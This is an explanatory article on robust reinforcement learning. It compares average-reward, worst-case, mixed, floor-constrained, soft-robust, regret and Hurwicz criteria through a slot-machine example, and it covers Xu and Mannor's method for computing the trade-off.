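# Trading off average reward against worst-case reward in reinforcement learning

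## What do average reward, worst-case reward and adaptive agent mean?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that act repeatedly and receive a numerical reward after each action. An agent can be any program or machine that chooses actions, such as a robot or a system that recommends treatments. Most of the theory looks for a way of acting that maximizes the expected total reward. That goal is well defined once the designer knows how the world will respond to each action. In practice, the designer has an estimate of those responses from limited data, and can usually name other models of the world that fit the data about as well. A way of acting that earns a lot under one model may earn little under another. The designer can judge it by its average reward over these models, by its worst-case reward, which is its reward under the least favorable model,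 or by a mixed objective, which is a weighted sum of the two. The comparison becomes harder when the agent can learn during the run which model is true, because it can then behave differently under different models.

### States, actions and returns

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for rewards and a table of transition probabilities. A state describes the current situation, such as a patient's condition. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, once these are known, earlier states and actions don't affect that chance.

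A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Following a policy produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, and the return is their total. For runs with no fixed end, the usual return is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The return varies from run to run because the transitions are random, and the policy may be too. An environment e is one complete specification of transition probabilities and rewards, and J(π, e) is the expected return of policy π in that environment.

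If the designer knows the environment, the agent doesn't need to remember the past. A classical result is that some policy that assigns a single action to each state achieves the highest expected discounted return of any policy, including those that use the entire history. This may not hold when the environment is unknown.

### Not knowing the environment

The uncertainty set contains every environment the designer considers possible. Grand-Clément describes a common way to build one. The designer counts the observed transitions and uses their frequencies as estimated probabilities. This estimate is the nominal model, the designer's single best guess. The set then includes every table of transition probabilities that differs from the estimate by at most some margin, which is smaller where there are more observations. If a set built this way has a 95% chance of containing the true environment,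 then with at least 95% probability, the policy chosen for the set's worst case will have an expected return in the true environment no lower than the one computed for that worst case.

The set can also be a short list. In their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) mention robots that may be in any of several possible worlds.

A prior over environments assigns probabilities to the members of an uncertainty set, which otherwise has none. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describes worst-case methods as taking a Knightian view of uncertainty, meaning that they assign no probabilities to the candidate environments.

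A small example illustrates most of what follows. An agent plays ten rounds on a two-armed slot machine, pulling one arm per round. There is only one state, so transitions don't matter, and there is no discounting. Environment A has a prior probability of 0.8.

| Payoff per round | Environment A (prior 0.8) | Environment B (prior 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe arm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Risky arm | 1 | 0 |

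Ten safe pulls return 5 in either environment. Ten risky pulls return 10 in A and nothing in B.

### Two meanings of "average"

Given a prior p, the average reward of a policy is its expected return weighted over environments:

average(π) = Σₑ p(e) · J(π, e)

The average reward is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 for ten risky pulls and 5 for ten safe pulls. A designer who has a nominal model but no prior uses the expected return under that model instead.

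The two versions differ in what an agent can learn from its payoffs. Suppose the designer replaces the prior with a nominal model in which the risky arm pays 0.8 in every round. Ten risky pulls still return 8. But under the prior, a single risky pull reveals whether the agent is in A or B, while in the nominal model the first payoff is always 0.8 and reveals nothing. The nominal model therefore gives the right score for an agent that ignores its payoffs, but it leaves out the value of learning from them. Even the scores match only when the environments differ just in their rewards, as A and B do. When environments differ in their transition probabilities, averaging those probabilities into one model generally changes the score as well.

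Much of the literature uses "average reward" to mean something else, the long-run reward per step. Suilen and colleagues, who also call it mean payoff, define it as the average reward per step over t steps as t grows without limit. Like discounting, it is a way of totaling reward within one environment, and it involves no prior. A policy that earns nothing for a thousand rounds and 1 in every later round has a long-run reward per step of 1, the same as a policy that earns 1 from the beginning. Reward that an agent gives up while learning about its environment therefore doesn't affect the measure, provided that the losses eventually stop, although they would matter a good deal over only ten rounds.

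### Three meanings of "worst case"

Worst-case reward, without further qualification, is the lowest expected return of a policy over the uncertainty set:

worst(π) = minₑ J(π, e)

The worst-case reward is 5 for ten safe pulls and 0 for ten risky ones. The prior doesn't affect it, so ten risky pulls would still score 0 if environment A had a probability of 0.999. Rigter counts this as a shortcoming, since a designer may give up performance in the vast majority of cases to improve it in a highly unlikely one. Because the formula takes an expectation within each environment, good and bad luck there average out, which Rigter considers natural when the policy will run many times in the same environment.

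The formula above does not account for bad luck within a known environment. Suppose the designer knows that the risky arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 in each round, independently, and 0 otherwise. Ten risky pulls still have an expected return of 8 and a lowest possible return of 0, but the chance of getting 0 has dropped from one in five to about one in ten million. The worst-case reward is now 8, because there is only one environment to minimize over.

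A designer who still worries about unlucky runs needs a criterion that depends on the spread of returns. A common one is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean return over a chosen fraction of the worst cases, such as the worst fifth. For the arm with independent payoffs, the worst fifth of ten-pull runs has a mean return of about 6.2. In the original problem, if we treat the prior as another source of chance, the worst fifth of cases has a mean return of 0. Rigter gives the example of an aggressive medical treatment that works best for most patients but harms a minority. Some designers would accept a slightly worse typical outcome to avoid that harm.

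We can rewrite the risk of bad luck as a worst case over distorted environments. Grand-Clément explains that the CVaR of the worst fifth of outcomes equals the lowest expected return from any reweighting of all the outcomes that raises no probability more than fivefold. This form is awkward to use over many steps, because a distortion at one step restricts which distortions are allowed at the others.

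The worst case can also be taken over reward functions alone, with the transition probabilities known. This is a special case of worst-case reward, since an environment includes its rewards, and the slot machine is an example. It is easier to handle because the expected return is linear in the rewards. The return is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy collects it. It is not linear in the transition probabilities, because changing one of them alters which states the agent visits from then on.

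Grand-Clément points out that in the standard definition, the history available to a policy contains past states and actions but not past rewards. An agent that never observes its rewards cannot learn which reward function it faces, even after a hundred pulls of the risky arm. In the slot machine example, however, the agent does observe each payoff.

### Fixed policies and adaptive agents

Under a fixed policy, the agent chooses its action, possibly at random, based only on the current state. Researchers call such policies stationary or memoryless. The slot machine has only one state, so a fixed policy for it is a single number, the probability of pulling the risky arm, which stays the same in every round. A policy can also depend on the round number, for example by playing the risky arm for three rounds and then the safe arm for seven. This is more flexible, but the agent still isn't learning,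 because nothing it observes affects what it does.

An adaptive agent's actions depend on its whole history. A very simple example is an agent that pulls the risky arm once and keeps pulling it if that gives a reward.

A learning algorithm, including its update rule, is a single history-dependent policy, although people often think of it as a procedure that produces a series of improving policies. In Grand-Clément's general definition, a policy is any function from finite histories to probabilities over actions. A learning algorithm fits this definition because it chooses each action using stored counts, beliefs or network weights, which it computes from its starting settings and the history, perhaps with the help of random numbers. It therefore has an expected return in each environment, like any other policy, so average(π) and worst(π) can be used unchanged to compare an agent that learns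 with one that does not.

The definition covers quite different designs. In *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) compute a small set of memoryless policies in advance and let a simple selector choose among them as observations come in, so the combination is adaptive even though each policy is fixed. Rigter discusses Bayes-adaptive agents, which start from a prior and update their belief (the current probability of each environment) after every step. In the slot machine example, the belief in A starts at 0.8 and becomes 1 or 0 after the first risky pull.

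A Bayes-adaptive agent can choose actions based on the current state alone if the state includes its belief. Whether a policy counts as fixed therefore depends on what the state includes, and the distinction between fixed and adaptive policies is useful only if the state leaves out the agent's memory.

Engelen and colleagues judge their portfolios by regret, which is how much less reward they get than the best policy for the true environment. Ten safe pulls have a regret of 5 in A and 0 in B, while ten risky pulls have a regret of 0 in A and 5 in B. In their own example, an actuator slips by an unknown amount between 0 and 1. The best single calibration has a worst-case regret of 1/4. A portfolio of three calibrations reduces this to 1/16, provided the selector finds the right one without losing any reward.

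### Static and changing nature

Researchers often describe the worst case as a game between the agent and "nature", an imaginary opponent who picks the environment that makes the return as low as possible. Nature represents a minimum, and using the term doesn't imply that the world is hostile. The worst-case return depends on the rules of the game. Static nature picks one environment from the uncertainty set for the whole run, while changing nature may pick a new one at every step.

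A small example from Grand-Clément shows when an adaptive agent can beat the best fixed policy. At every second step the agent returns to a fork with two exits. One exit leads to a reward of 1 and the other to a reward of 0, but the agent does not know which is which. The best fixed policy tosses a fair coin at every visit. Against static nature, an adaptive agent can do better by tossing the coin once, seeing where it ends up, and taking the good exit from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the example's formulas give a guaranteed return of about 4.29 for this agent and 2.37 for the fixed policy. Changing nature can swap the exits between visits, so what the agent learned earlier does not help, and tossing the coin every time is optimal again.

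The appropriate kind of nature depends on the application. For example, the unknown weight of a robot's arm stays the same during a run, but the traffic around a vehicle changes.

The rules must also specify what nature's choice may depend on. Suilen and colleagues give an example with two actions whose outcomes depend on the same probability, which nature can set anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. A high value is bad for one action and good for the other. The agent can secure an expected reward of 75 if nature must choose without knowing the agent's action, but only 55 if nature may choose after seeing it.

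### Rectangular and coupled sets

An uncertainty set is rectangular if knowing what is true of one state and action tells you nothing about any other. The name comes from geometry, because the range of one coordinate in a rectangle does not depend on the value of the other. In a coupled set, what is true of one state and action can limit what is possible for another.

Suilen and colleagues illustrate the difference with three unknown transition probabilities. In the rectangular version, each can take any value between 0.1 and 0.9. In the coupled version, the first lies between 0.1 and 0.4, the second is twice the first, and the third equals the first, so an agent that has learned one of them knows all three. In an intermediate case, called s-rectangular, the unknown values for actions in the same state may depend on one another, but those for different states may not. The fork is s-rectangular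 because if one exit is good, the other must be bad. The slot machine is fully rectangular because the payoff of the risky arm is the only unknown.

Rectangular sets simplify the problem considerably. For unknown transition probabilities, Grand-Clément proves that with a rectangular set (closed and bounded, as a technical condition), the best achievable worst-case reward is the same under static and changing nature, and some fixed policy attains it. However, a rectangular set allows every probability to take its worst value at the same time, even when no plausible world looks like that, and Rigter notes that this makes already cautious policies more cautious. Short lists of environments are usually coupled, because each environment fixes all the probabilities together, so a robot that finds one floor slippery has evidence about the floor in the next room.

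## How can average and worst-case reward be combined into one objective?

In the slot machine example, ten risky pulls have a higher average reward than ten safe pulls but a lower worst-case reward. A designer who cares about both criteria needs a way to combine them.

### What goes wrong with either criterion alone

A policy that is optimal for the nominal model can do very badly in another environment. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Panaganti and Kalathil (2022) consider uncertainty sets that contain only the nominal model and one other environment, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. They prove that in some such problems, with γ close to 1, the nominal-optimal policy falls short of the best achievable worst-case reward by at least c/(1−γ), where c is a positive constant. No policy can have a return above 1/(1−γ), so up to a constant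 factor, the nominal-optimal policy can be as bad as an arbitrary one.

An endless, discounted version of the slot machine has the same feature. If the nominal model is environment A, the nominal-optimal policy always pulls the risky arm and so earns nothing in B, where the safe arm would return 0.5/(1−γ), or 50 when γ is 0.99. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common.

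Panaganti and Kalathil also ran a small experiment in which a gambler bets on coin flips until the balance reaches $100 or zero. The nominal model has a 60% chance of heads. The policy that was optimal for this model won far less often as they lowered the chance of heads, and a policy planned for the worst case consistently did better.

Planning only for the worst case has costs too. Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, make four complaints about it:

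- The resulting policy may be mediocre in every environment.
- How good the policy is depends heavily on exactly which environments are in the uncertainty set, and designers often settle that by an ad hoc rule.
- The nominal model may be close to the truth, so the reward under it helps to predict what the agent will really earn. Worst-case planning treats the nominal model as just another member of the set.
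- Insisting on the maximum of one criterion can make the other drop dramatically, when a policy slightly below both maxima might be satisfactory on both.

The choice of set can matter a lot. If the slot machine example also includes an environment C in which neither arm ever pays, every policy has a worst-case reward of 0, so the criterion ranks all policies equally, however unlikely C is.

Ties like this can also occur in ordinary uncertainty sets. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with two states, only one of which gives a reward. From the other state, one action reaches the rewarding state with an unknown probability ξ between 0 and 0.5, and a second action reaches it with probability 2ξ. In the worst case ξ is 0 and neither action reaches it, so all policies tie. But the second action is better for every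 other value of ξ. With ξ at 0.25 and a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing the second action gives an expected return of 4.5, against about 2.9 for the first.

Abate and colleagues propose a way to break ties among the policies with the best worst-case reward. They look for one that no other policy dominates, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. This keeps the worst-case reward as high as possible, so it doesn't help a designer who would accept a slightly lower worst-case reward for a much higher average.

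### The weighted sum

The mixed objective allows that exchange:

mixed(π) = λ · average(π) + (1−λ) · worst(π)

The objective reduces to the average when λ = 1 and to the worst case when λ = 0. Xu and Mannor define the average as the expected return under the nominal model. As far as they knew, they were the first to try to address the excessive caution of worst-case planning in Markov decision processes.

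In the slot machine, the expected return of a fixed policy that pulls the risky arm with probability q is

- in A: 10 × (q × 1 + (1−q) × 0.5) = 5 + 5q
- in B: 10 × (q × 0 + (1−q) × 0.5) = 5 − 5q

With the prior of 0.8 on A, the average reward is 5 + 3q. The worst-case reward is 5 − 5q. The mixed objective is therefore

λ(5 + 3q) + (1−λ)(5 − 5q) = 5 + q(8λ − 5)

The score rises with q when λ is above 5/8 and falls when λ is below it, so the best fixed policy always pulls the risky arm in the first case and never pulls it in the second. At λ = 5/8, every value of q gives a score of 5. The best score is 5 with λ = 0.5, from ten safe pulls, and 6.4 with λ = 0.8, from ten risky pulls.

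Xu and Mannor prove that, when the rewards are uncertain, every Pareto efficient policy maximizes the weighted sum for some λ, and every policy that maximizes it for a λ strictly between 0 and 1 is Pareto efficient. This result depends on letting the agent randomize. If the agent picks one of two policies at random before the run and then sticks to it, its average reward is exactly the corresponding blend of the two averages. Its worst-case reward is at least the same blend of the two worst cases, because the two policies may do worst in different environments. The curve of best achievable pairs is therefore concave, so at each point on it some straight line touches the curve without crossing it, and the slope of that line corresponds to λ.

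The second half of the statement excludes λ = 0 because ties like those in the two-state example can occur there. Any positive λ breaks such ties in favor of the higher average, so no dominated policy can be optimal if the prior gives every environment positive probability.

The weighted sum may still be awkward for a designer who wants a particular compromise. In the slot machine example, the curve is a straight line, and gaining one unit of worst-case reward lowers average reward by 0.6 units. Every value of q is Pareto efficient, but no λ makes q = 0.2 the only optimum.

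### A floor under the worst case

The oldest form of the idea does single out such a compromise. Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, were writing about statistical procedures, which they judged by risk, meaning expected loss. They proposed to consider only procedures whose maximum risk exceeds the lowest achievable maximum by no more than a given amount. Among these, the statistician picks the one with the lowest average risk under a prior guessed from previous experience. In terms of rewards, this means:

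maximize average(π) subject to worst(π) ≥ d

where d is a floor that the designer chooses. The best achievable worst-case reward in the slot machine is 5 for a fixed policy. A designer willing to give up 1 unit of it sets the floor at 4. The condition 5 − 5q ≥ 4 then limits q to 0.2, and the average reward is 5.6.

The floor and the weight are closely related. The standard way to handle such a condition is to add a penalty for violating it and maximize

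average(π) + m · (worst(π) − d)

where the number m ≥ 0 is called a Lagrange multiplier. For a given m, the constant m · d has no effect on which policy is best. Dividing the rest by 1 + m gives the mixed objective with λ = 1/(1 + m). In the slot machine, any floor between 0 and 5 leads to m = 3/5 and so to λ = 5/8, the weight at which all values of q tie. The floor is what picks one of them.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, make the same connection for neural networks that choose actions. They take the worst case over small changes to what the agent observes, such as sensor noise or deliberate tampering, rather than over environments. Several existing training methods add a robustness term with a constant weight to the usual objective. Andam and colleagues show that this amounts to solving a problem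 with a floor while holding the multiplier fixed. They instead adjust the multiplier during training, raising it whenever the policy is below the floor.

A floor is often easier to explain than a weight, since it is in the same units as the reward. But it treats all worst-case rewards at or above the floor alike. A designer with a floor of 4 would accept a drop in worst-case reward from 5 to 4 for an extra 0.01 of average reward.

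### Weighting by confidence

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg, building on Hodges and Lehmann, proposed the weighted sum as a rule for choice, to explain how people bet when they don't trust their own probability estimates. In his best-known example, one third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are yellow or black in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on yellow, but would also rather bet on "yellow or black" than on "red or black". No probabilities fit both choices, because the first implies that the probability of yellow is below one third and the second implies that it is above one third.

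The weighted sum fits both. Suppose the prize is worth 6, the person's best estimate is that each color has a probability of one third, and that estimate gets a weight of 1/4.

| Bet | Value under best estimate | Lowest possible value | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Yellow | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red or black | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Yellow or black | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In Ellsberg's version, the weight represents the person's confidence in the estimate. As more evidence raises that confidence, the weight moves toward 1 and the person chooses more like someone who simply maximizes an average.

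One objection is that this counts the bad cases twice, since the estimate already includes them at what the person considers their proper probability. Ellsberg answered that a best estimate may still be a poor one. Someone who knows how little evidence lies behind it may reasonably ask how much they could lose if it is wrong, especially when the stakes are high. He did not claim that this settles whether the rule is rational, but he did not find the arguments against it compelling either. The objection is stronger when the prior comes from good data, which is also when Ellsberg would set λ close to 1.

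### One coin, tossed at the start

The mixed objective can be rewritten as a pure worst case over a smaller set of possibilities. Take the version in which the average is the expected return under a nominal model e₀. That term does not depend on which environment nature picks, so it can move inside the minimum:

λ · J(π, e₀) + (1−λ) · minₑ J(π, e) = minₑ [λ · J(π, e₀) + (1−λ) · J(π, e)]

The expression in brackets is the policy's expected return when a biased coin, flipped before the run, decides the environment. With probability λ the coin comes up heads and the whole run takes place in the nominal model. Otherwise, the whole run takes place in the environment e, which is chosen to minimize the policy's return. The agent does not see the result of the flip. Maximizing the mixed objective means finding the policy with the highest expected return under this worst-case choice of e.

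With a prior p in place of the nominal model, heads means that the environment comes from the prior. It also makes no difference if nature picks its environment at random, since an average of several returns is never below the lowest of them. The general identity is

mixed(π) = min over μ of Σₑ [λ p(e) + (1−λ) μ(e)] · J(π, e)

where μ can be any probability distribution over the uncertainty set. At λ = 0, nature may use any distribution it likes, which gives the ordinary worst case. At a positive λ, it must give each environment e a probability of at least λp(e). The set of allowed distributions shrinks as λ rises, until at λ = 1 it contains only the prior.

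In the slot machine, nature chooses the probability of A from the range 0.8λ to 1 − 0.2λ, which is 0.4 to 0.9 when λ = 0.5. A policy's mixed score is its lowest expected return over this range, so its expected return is guaranteed to be at least that score if the true probability is in the range. For example, ten risky pulls score 7.2 at λ = 0.9, and their expected return is at least 7.2 as long as the true probability of A is at least 0.72. A designer who finds "weight on the average" hard to interpret can instead choose λ by considering how far off the prior might be.

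In this example, B is the worst environment for every fixed policy that ever pulls the risky arm. The mixed objective therefore ranks the fixed policies exactly as an ordinary average would if the probability of A were lowered to 0.8λ. The switch comes at λ = 5/8 because 0.8λ is then one half, which makes the two arms equally good. When different policies have different worst environments, there may be no single prior that reproduces the ranking, and there is none for the bets on the urn.

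The derivation doesn't require a fixed policy, so the identity also holds for adaptive agents. But the smaller set is coupled even if the original uncertainty set was rectangular, because one toss determines the environment for the whole run. An agent that could tell that its first transition came from the adversarial environment would know that all the later ones will too. The theorem that some fixed policy is optimal for a rectangular set therefore doesn't apply to the smaller set.

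### A coin at every step

Some methods toss a new coin at each step. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, do this by changing Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return Q(s, a) from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Ordinary Q-learning values the next state s′ by its best action. Klima and colleagues value it at

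(1−κ) · maxₐ Q(s′, a) + κ · minₐ Q(s′, a)

This is the value of the next state if an attacker takes control there with probability κ and chooses the worst available action. The intended applications are systems such as power grids, where a component may occasionally fail or come under attack.

A related construction applies the mixing to the transition probabilities. *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the δ-contamination set, which contains, for each state and action, every distribution of the form

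(1−δ) · nominal distribution + δ · any distribution over states

In the worst case, the agent follows the nominal model with probability 1−δ and otherwise lands in the state with the lowest value. The formula has the same form as the one-coin identity, but it applies separately to each state-action pair, so the uncertainty set is rectangular.

Mixing at every step can give very different results from mixing once. Over a run of 20 steps, a per-step probability of κ = 0.05 and a single coin flip with λ = 0.95 both produce one adversarial step on average, but they distribute these steps differently across runs.

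| Adversarial steps in a run of 20 | One coin, λ = 0.95 | A coin at every step, κ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Exactly one | 0% | 38% |
| Two to nineteen | 0% | 26% |
| All twenty | 5% | almost 0% |

The 36% chance of meeting no adversarial step in 20 steps is 0.95²⁰. This chance keeps falling as the run gets longer, and after 200 steps it is below one in 20,000. To keep it at 95% over 20 steps, κ would have to be about 0.0026. If a single coin flip decides whether the whole run is adversarial, the chance is the same for a run of any length.

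Whether this changes the decision depends on how much damage one bad step can do. A fixed policy on the slot machine gets the same score under both schemes, because its expected return depends only on the expected number of adversarial rounds. But a robot might earn 1 for crossing a ledge in 20 steps, but fall and earn nothing at the first adversarial step, while a detour always earns 0.8. If one coin flip decides the whole episode, crossing has an expected return of 0.95, so the robot should cross. Flipping a coin at every step lowers that to 0.36, which makes the detour better.

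Klima and colleagues observed this growing caution in a grid world with puddles. Each move gave a reward of −1, and stepping into a puddle gave −100 and sent the robot back to the start. Ordinary Q-learning found a path of six steps. With κ = 0.01 the path was equally long but stayed further from the puddles, and with κ = 0.1 it took eight steps. When they kept κ at 0.1 and varied the true probability of attack between 0.025 and 0.2, their methods still beat the ordinary ones in most cases. A rough estimate of that probability may therefore be good enough for choosing κ, although both of their test problems were small grids.

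Mixing at every step is popular partly because it is convenient. The algorithm needs only the value of the next state, so a small change to a standard update rule is enough. Klima and colleagues prove that their version of Q-learning converges for any fixed κ. Mixing at every step is a good model of occasional faults, but the wrong one for an environment that is unknown but stays the same throughout a run. It also removes the benefit of learning, because each toss is independent of the others.

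### Averaging over the worst environments

The worst-case term in the mixed objective depends on a single environment, which may be a very unlikely one. A designer with a prior can replace that term by the CVaR over environments, which is the average of a policy's expected returns over the worst fraction β of the prior:

soft-robust(π) = λ · average(π) + (1−λ) · CVaR_β(π)

Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, study this criterion for agents that must learn from a fixed set of recorded data. They propose it as an improvement on the percentile criterion, which maximizes the return that a policy reaches with a given level of confidence. The percentile criterion leaves out the average and everything below the chosen percentile. In the slot machine, ten risky pulls return 10 with 80% probability, so their percentile score at 75% confidence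 is 10, even though they could earn nothing in B. Their CVaR for the worst quarter is 2, because B makes up four fifths of that quarter.

Lobo and colleagues show that the soft-robust criterion is also a worst case over reweighted environments. Nature may choose any probabilities ξ that satisfy

λ · p(e) ≤ ξ(e) ≤ [λ + (1−λ)/β] · p(e)

The lower limit is the same as in the one-coin identity. The new upper limit prevents nature from putting a large weight on an environment with very low prior probability. The upper limit disappears as β approaches 0. Once β is no larger than the probability of the worst environment, the soft-robust criterion equals the mixed objective. In the slot machine, this happens at β = 0.2. With β = 0.5, the worst half of cases consists of B and part of A, and a fixed policy scores 5 + q(1 + 2λ), so the risky arm is better for every λ.

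The extra environment C, where no action earns any reward, would hardly affect this score if its prior probability were 0.001. In that respect, the soft-robust criterion addresses Xu and Mannor's complaint about arbitrary uncertainty sets. But both of its terms rely on the prior, so it gives less protection to someone who doubts the prior.

Lobo and colleagues also show that planning for a single model with averaged transition probabilities leads to the "optimizer's curse". An algorithm that picks the policy with the highest estimated return tends to pick one whose return it has overestimated, so the real return is disappointing on average. If the algorithm instead averages the returns over the models, and the prior is right, the expected disappointment is zero. Adding weight to the CVaR term can only increase the average amount by which the real return exceeds the estimate.

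Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, likewise apply CVaR to the uncertainty about the environment and not to good or bad luck within it. They argue that this suits applications such as autonomous driving, where the system is nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from missing information. They also use a smoother criterion, which for a cautious agent can be written as

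−(1/k) · log Σₑ p(e) · exp(−k · J(π, e))

The criterion is close to the average reward when k is near 0 and close to the worst-case reward when k is very large. In the slot machine, the best fixed policy has q of about 0.14/k, capped at 1, so the criterion selects compromises that the weighted sum does not. A drawback is that k depends on the units of reward, so a designer who switches from dollars to cents has to divide k by 100. The mixed objective needs no such adjustment. It keeps a property that Grand-Clément notes for a known environment, that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change which policies are optimal.

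### Criteria that need no prior

Minimax regret makes a policy's largest regret over the environments as small as possible:

minimize maxₑ [max over π′ of J(π′, e) − J(π, e)]

A fixed policy in the slot machine has a regret of 5 − 5q in A and 5q in B. The larger of the two is smallest at q = 0.5, where both are 2.5. Including environment C would not change this, because every policy gets the same reward in it and so has zero regret. This is an advantage over worst-case reward, which can be the same for every policy if they all do equally badly in one environment.

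A weakness of regret is that the ranking of two policies can depend on which other arms are available. With the original two arms, an even mix has a maximum regret of 2.5, and ten safe pulls have a maximum regret of 5. Adding a third arm that pays 1 per round in B and nothing in A raises the best possible return in B to 10. The even mix then has a regret of 7.5 in B, while the safe pulls have a regret of 5 in both environments. The safe pulls now rank higher, although neither policy uses the new arm. Adding an arm can't change how two existing policies rank by average reward, worst-case reward, or any weighted sum of the two.

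The Hurwicz criterion, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, mixes the worst environment with the best one:

hurwicz(π) = α · maxₑ J(π, e) + (1−α) · minₑ J(π, e)

The weight α expresses optimism. In the slot machine, the score is 5 + q(10α − 5), so the best fixed policy switches to the risky arm at α = 1/2, even if A has a prior probability of 0.001. The criterion may suit a designer who has no idea which environments are likely, but one with a usable nominal model would be discarding that information.

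The criteria recommend quite different fixed policies for the same slot machine:

| Criterion | Value for a fixed policy | Best probability q of the risky arm |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 5 + 3q | 1 |
| Worst-case reward | 5 − 5q | 0 |
| Mixed objective | 5 + q(8λ − 5) | 0 if λ < 5/8, 1 if λ > 5/8 |
| Average with a floor of 4 | 5 + 3q, with q at most 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Soft-robust, worst half | 5 + q(1 + 2λ) | 1 |
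| Minimax regret | larger of 5 − 5q and 5q, to minimize | 0.5 |
| Hurwicz | 5 + q(10α − 5) | 0 if α < 1/2, 1 if α > 1/2 |

The criteria also respond differently to a change in the prior. If the probability of A drops from 0.8 to 0.6, the mixed objective favors the risky arm only when λ exceeds 5/6. The soft-robust criterion, which favored it at every weight, now does so only when λ exceeds 3/4. The floor of 4 still allows q = 0.2, but the average reward there falls from 5.6 to 5.2. The results for minimax regret and the Hurwicz criterion don't change.

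## How is the best trade-off computed, and how is the weight chosen?

When only the rewards are uncertain, one computation solves the problem for every value of λ, so a designer who is unsure about λ doesn't have to solve a separate optimization problem for each value. Xu and Mannor published this method in 2006.

### Solving for every weight in one pass

The method assumes that the designer knows the transition probabilities and has a nominal reward r̄(s, a) for each state and action. The true rewards satisfy linear inequalities, such as upper and lower limits, and each inequality involves the rewards of only one state. The true rewards in a state may change each time it is visited.

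For a run with a fixed number of steps, the computation starts at the last step and works backward. Let C(s) be the best mixed score from state s onward, with C = 0 after the last step. If the agent picks action a with probability q(a), then

C(s) = max over q of min over r of Σₐ q(a) · [λ r̄(s, a) + (1−λ) r(s, a) + Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) · C(s′)]

The first two terms in brackets mix the nominal reward for this step with the reward that nature picks. The last term adds the best mixed score from the next state. One number per state is enough because the nominal run and the worst-case run pass through the states with the same probabilities. When transitions are uncertain, these probabilities can differ, and the best policy may need memory, as the next section explains.

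For endless discounted runs, Xu and Mannor use a linear program, which maximizes a linear function subject to linear constraints. Its main variables are the state-action frequencies x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. They must balance in every state s′:

Σₐ x(s′, a) = start(s′) + γ · Σₛ,ₐ p(s′|s, a) · x(s, a)

Here start(s′) is the probability that the run begins in s′. The left side counts visits to s′, and the right side counts the ways of getting there. Any nonnegative numbers that satisfy these equations correspond to a fixed policy, which picks action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, ·) over all actions.

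The nominal return is Σ r̄(s, a) · x(s, a), which is linear in x. The worst-case return is the minimum of Σ r(s, a) · x(s, a) over the possible rewards. Linear programming duality turns this minimum into the maximum of a second linear program with the same value. That maximization can then be combined with the one over x into a single maximization, in which λ appears only in the objective.

This explains why the best score is piecewise linear in λ. The constraints define a region with flat sides and finitely many corners, and for each λ some corner is optimal. The score of a given policy is

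worst(π) + λ · [average(π) − worst(π)]

which is a straight line in λ. The best score at each λ is the height of the highest of finitely many lines, so it consists of straight pieces joined at kinks.

The algorithm starts at λ = 0 with the policy that has the best worst-case reward, breaking ties by higher average reward. It then considers the neighboring corners with a higher average and moves to the one that gains the most average reward per unit of worst-case reward lost. As λ rises, this corner is the first to become better than the current one. The algorithm repeats this step until no neighbor has a higher average.

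To illustrate the steps, suppose the slot machine has a third, middle arm that pays 0.75 per round in environment A and 0.4 in environment B.

| Ten pulls of | Average reward | Worst-case reward | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe arm | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Middle arm | 6.8 | 4 | 4 + 2.8λ |
| Risky arm | 8 | 0 | 8λ |

The algorithm starts with the safe arm. Switching to the middle arm gains 1.8 units of average reward for each unit of worst-case reward lost, while switching to the risky arm gains only 0.6. The algorithm therefore moves to the middle arm, which becomes the best choice at λ ≈ 0.36. Switching from there to the risky arm gains 0.3 units per unit lost, and the risky arm becomes the best choice at λ ≈ 0.77. The remaining efficient fixed policies randomize between neighbors on this path, either safe and middle or middle and risky.

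Two steps are enough here, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Xu and Mannor note that the algorithm still works well in practice, as related methods for linear programs do.

### A machine that wears out

The test problem is machine maintenance. At each stage the operator either replaces the machine at a known cost or keeps running it, in which case it may wear by one level. The running cost at wear level h has a nominal value cₕ and may lie anywhere between cₕ − uₕ and cₕ + uₕ. Both cₕ and uₕ grow with wear.

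Lower costs are better. As λ goes from 1 to 0, the nominal cost rises from about 16.8 to 18.8, and the worst-case cost falls from about 29.3 to 25.7. Full caution (λ = 0) therefore removes about 1.8 units of worst-case cost for each unit it adds to the nominal cost. The first steps away from λ = 1 remove the most per unit added, at least 1.8, because the curve of efficient pairs bends.

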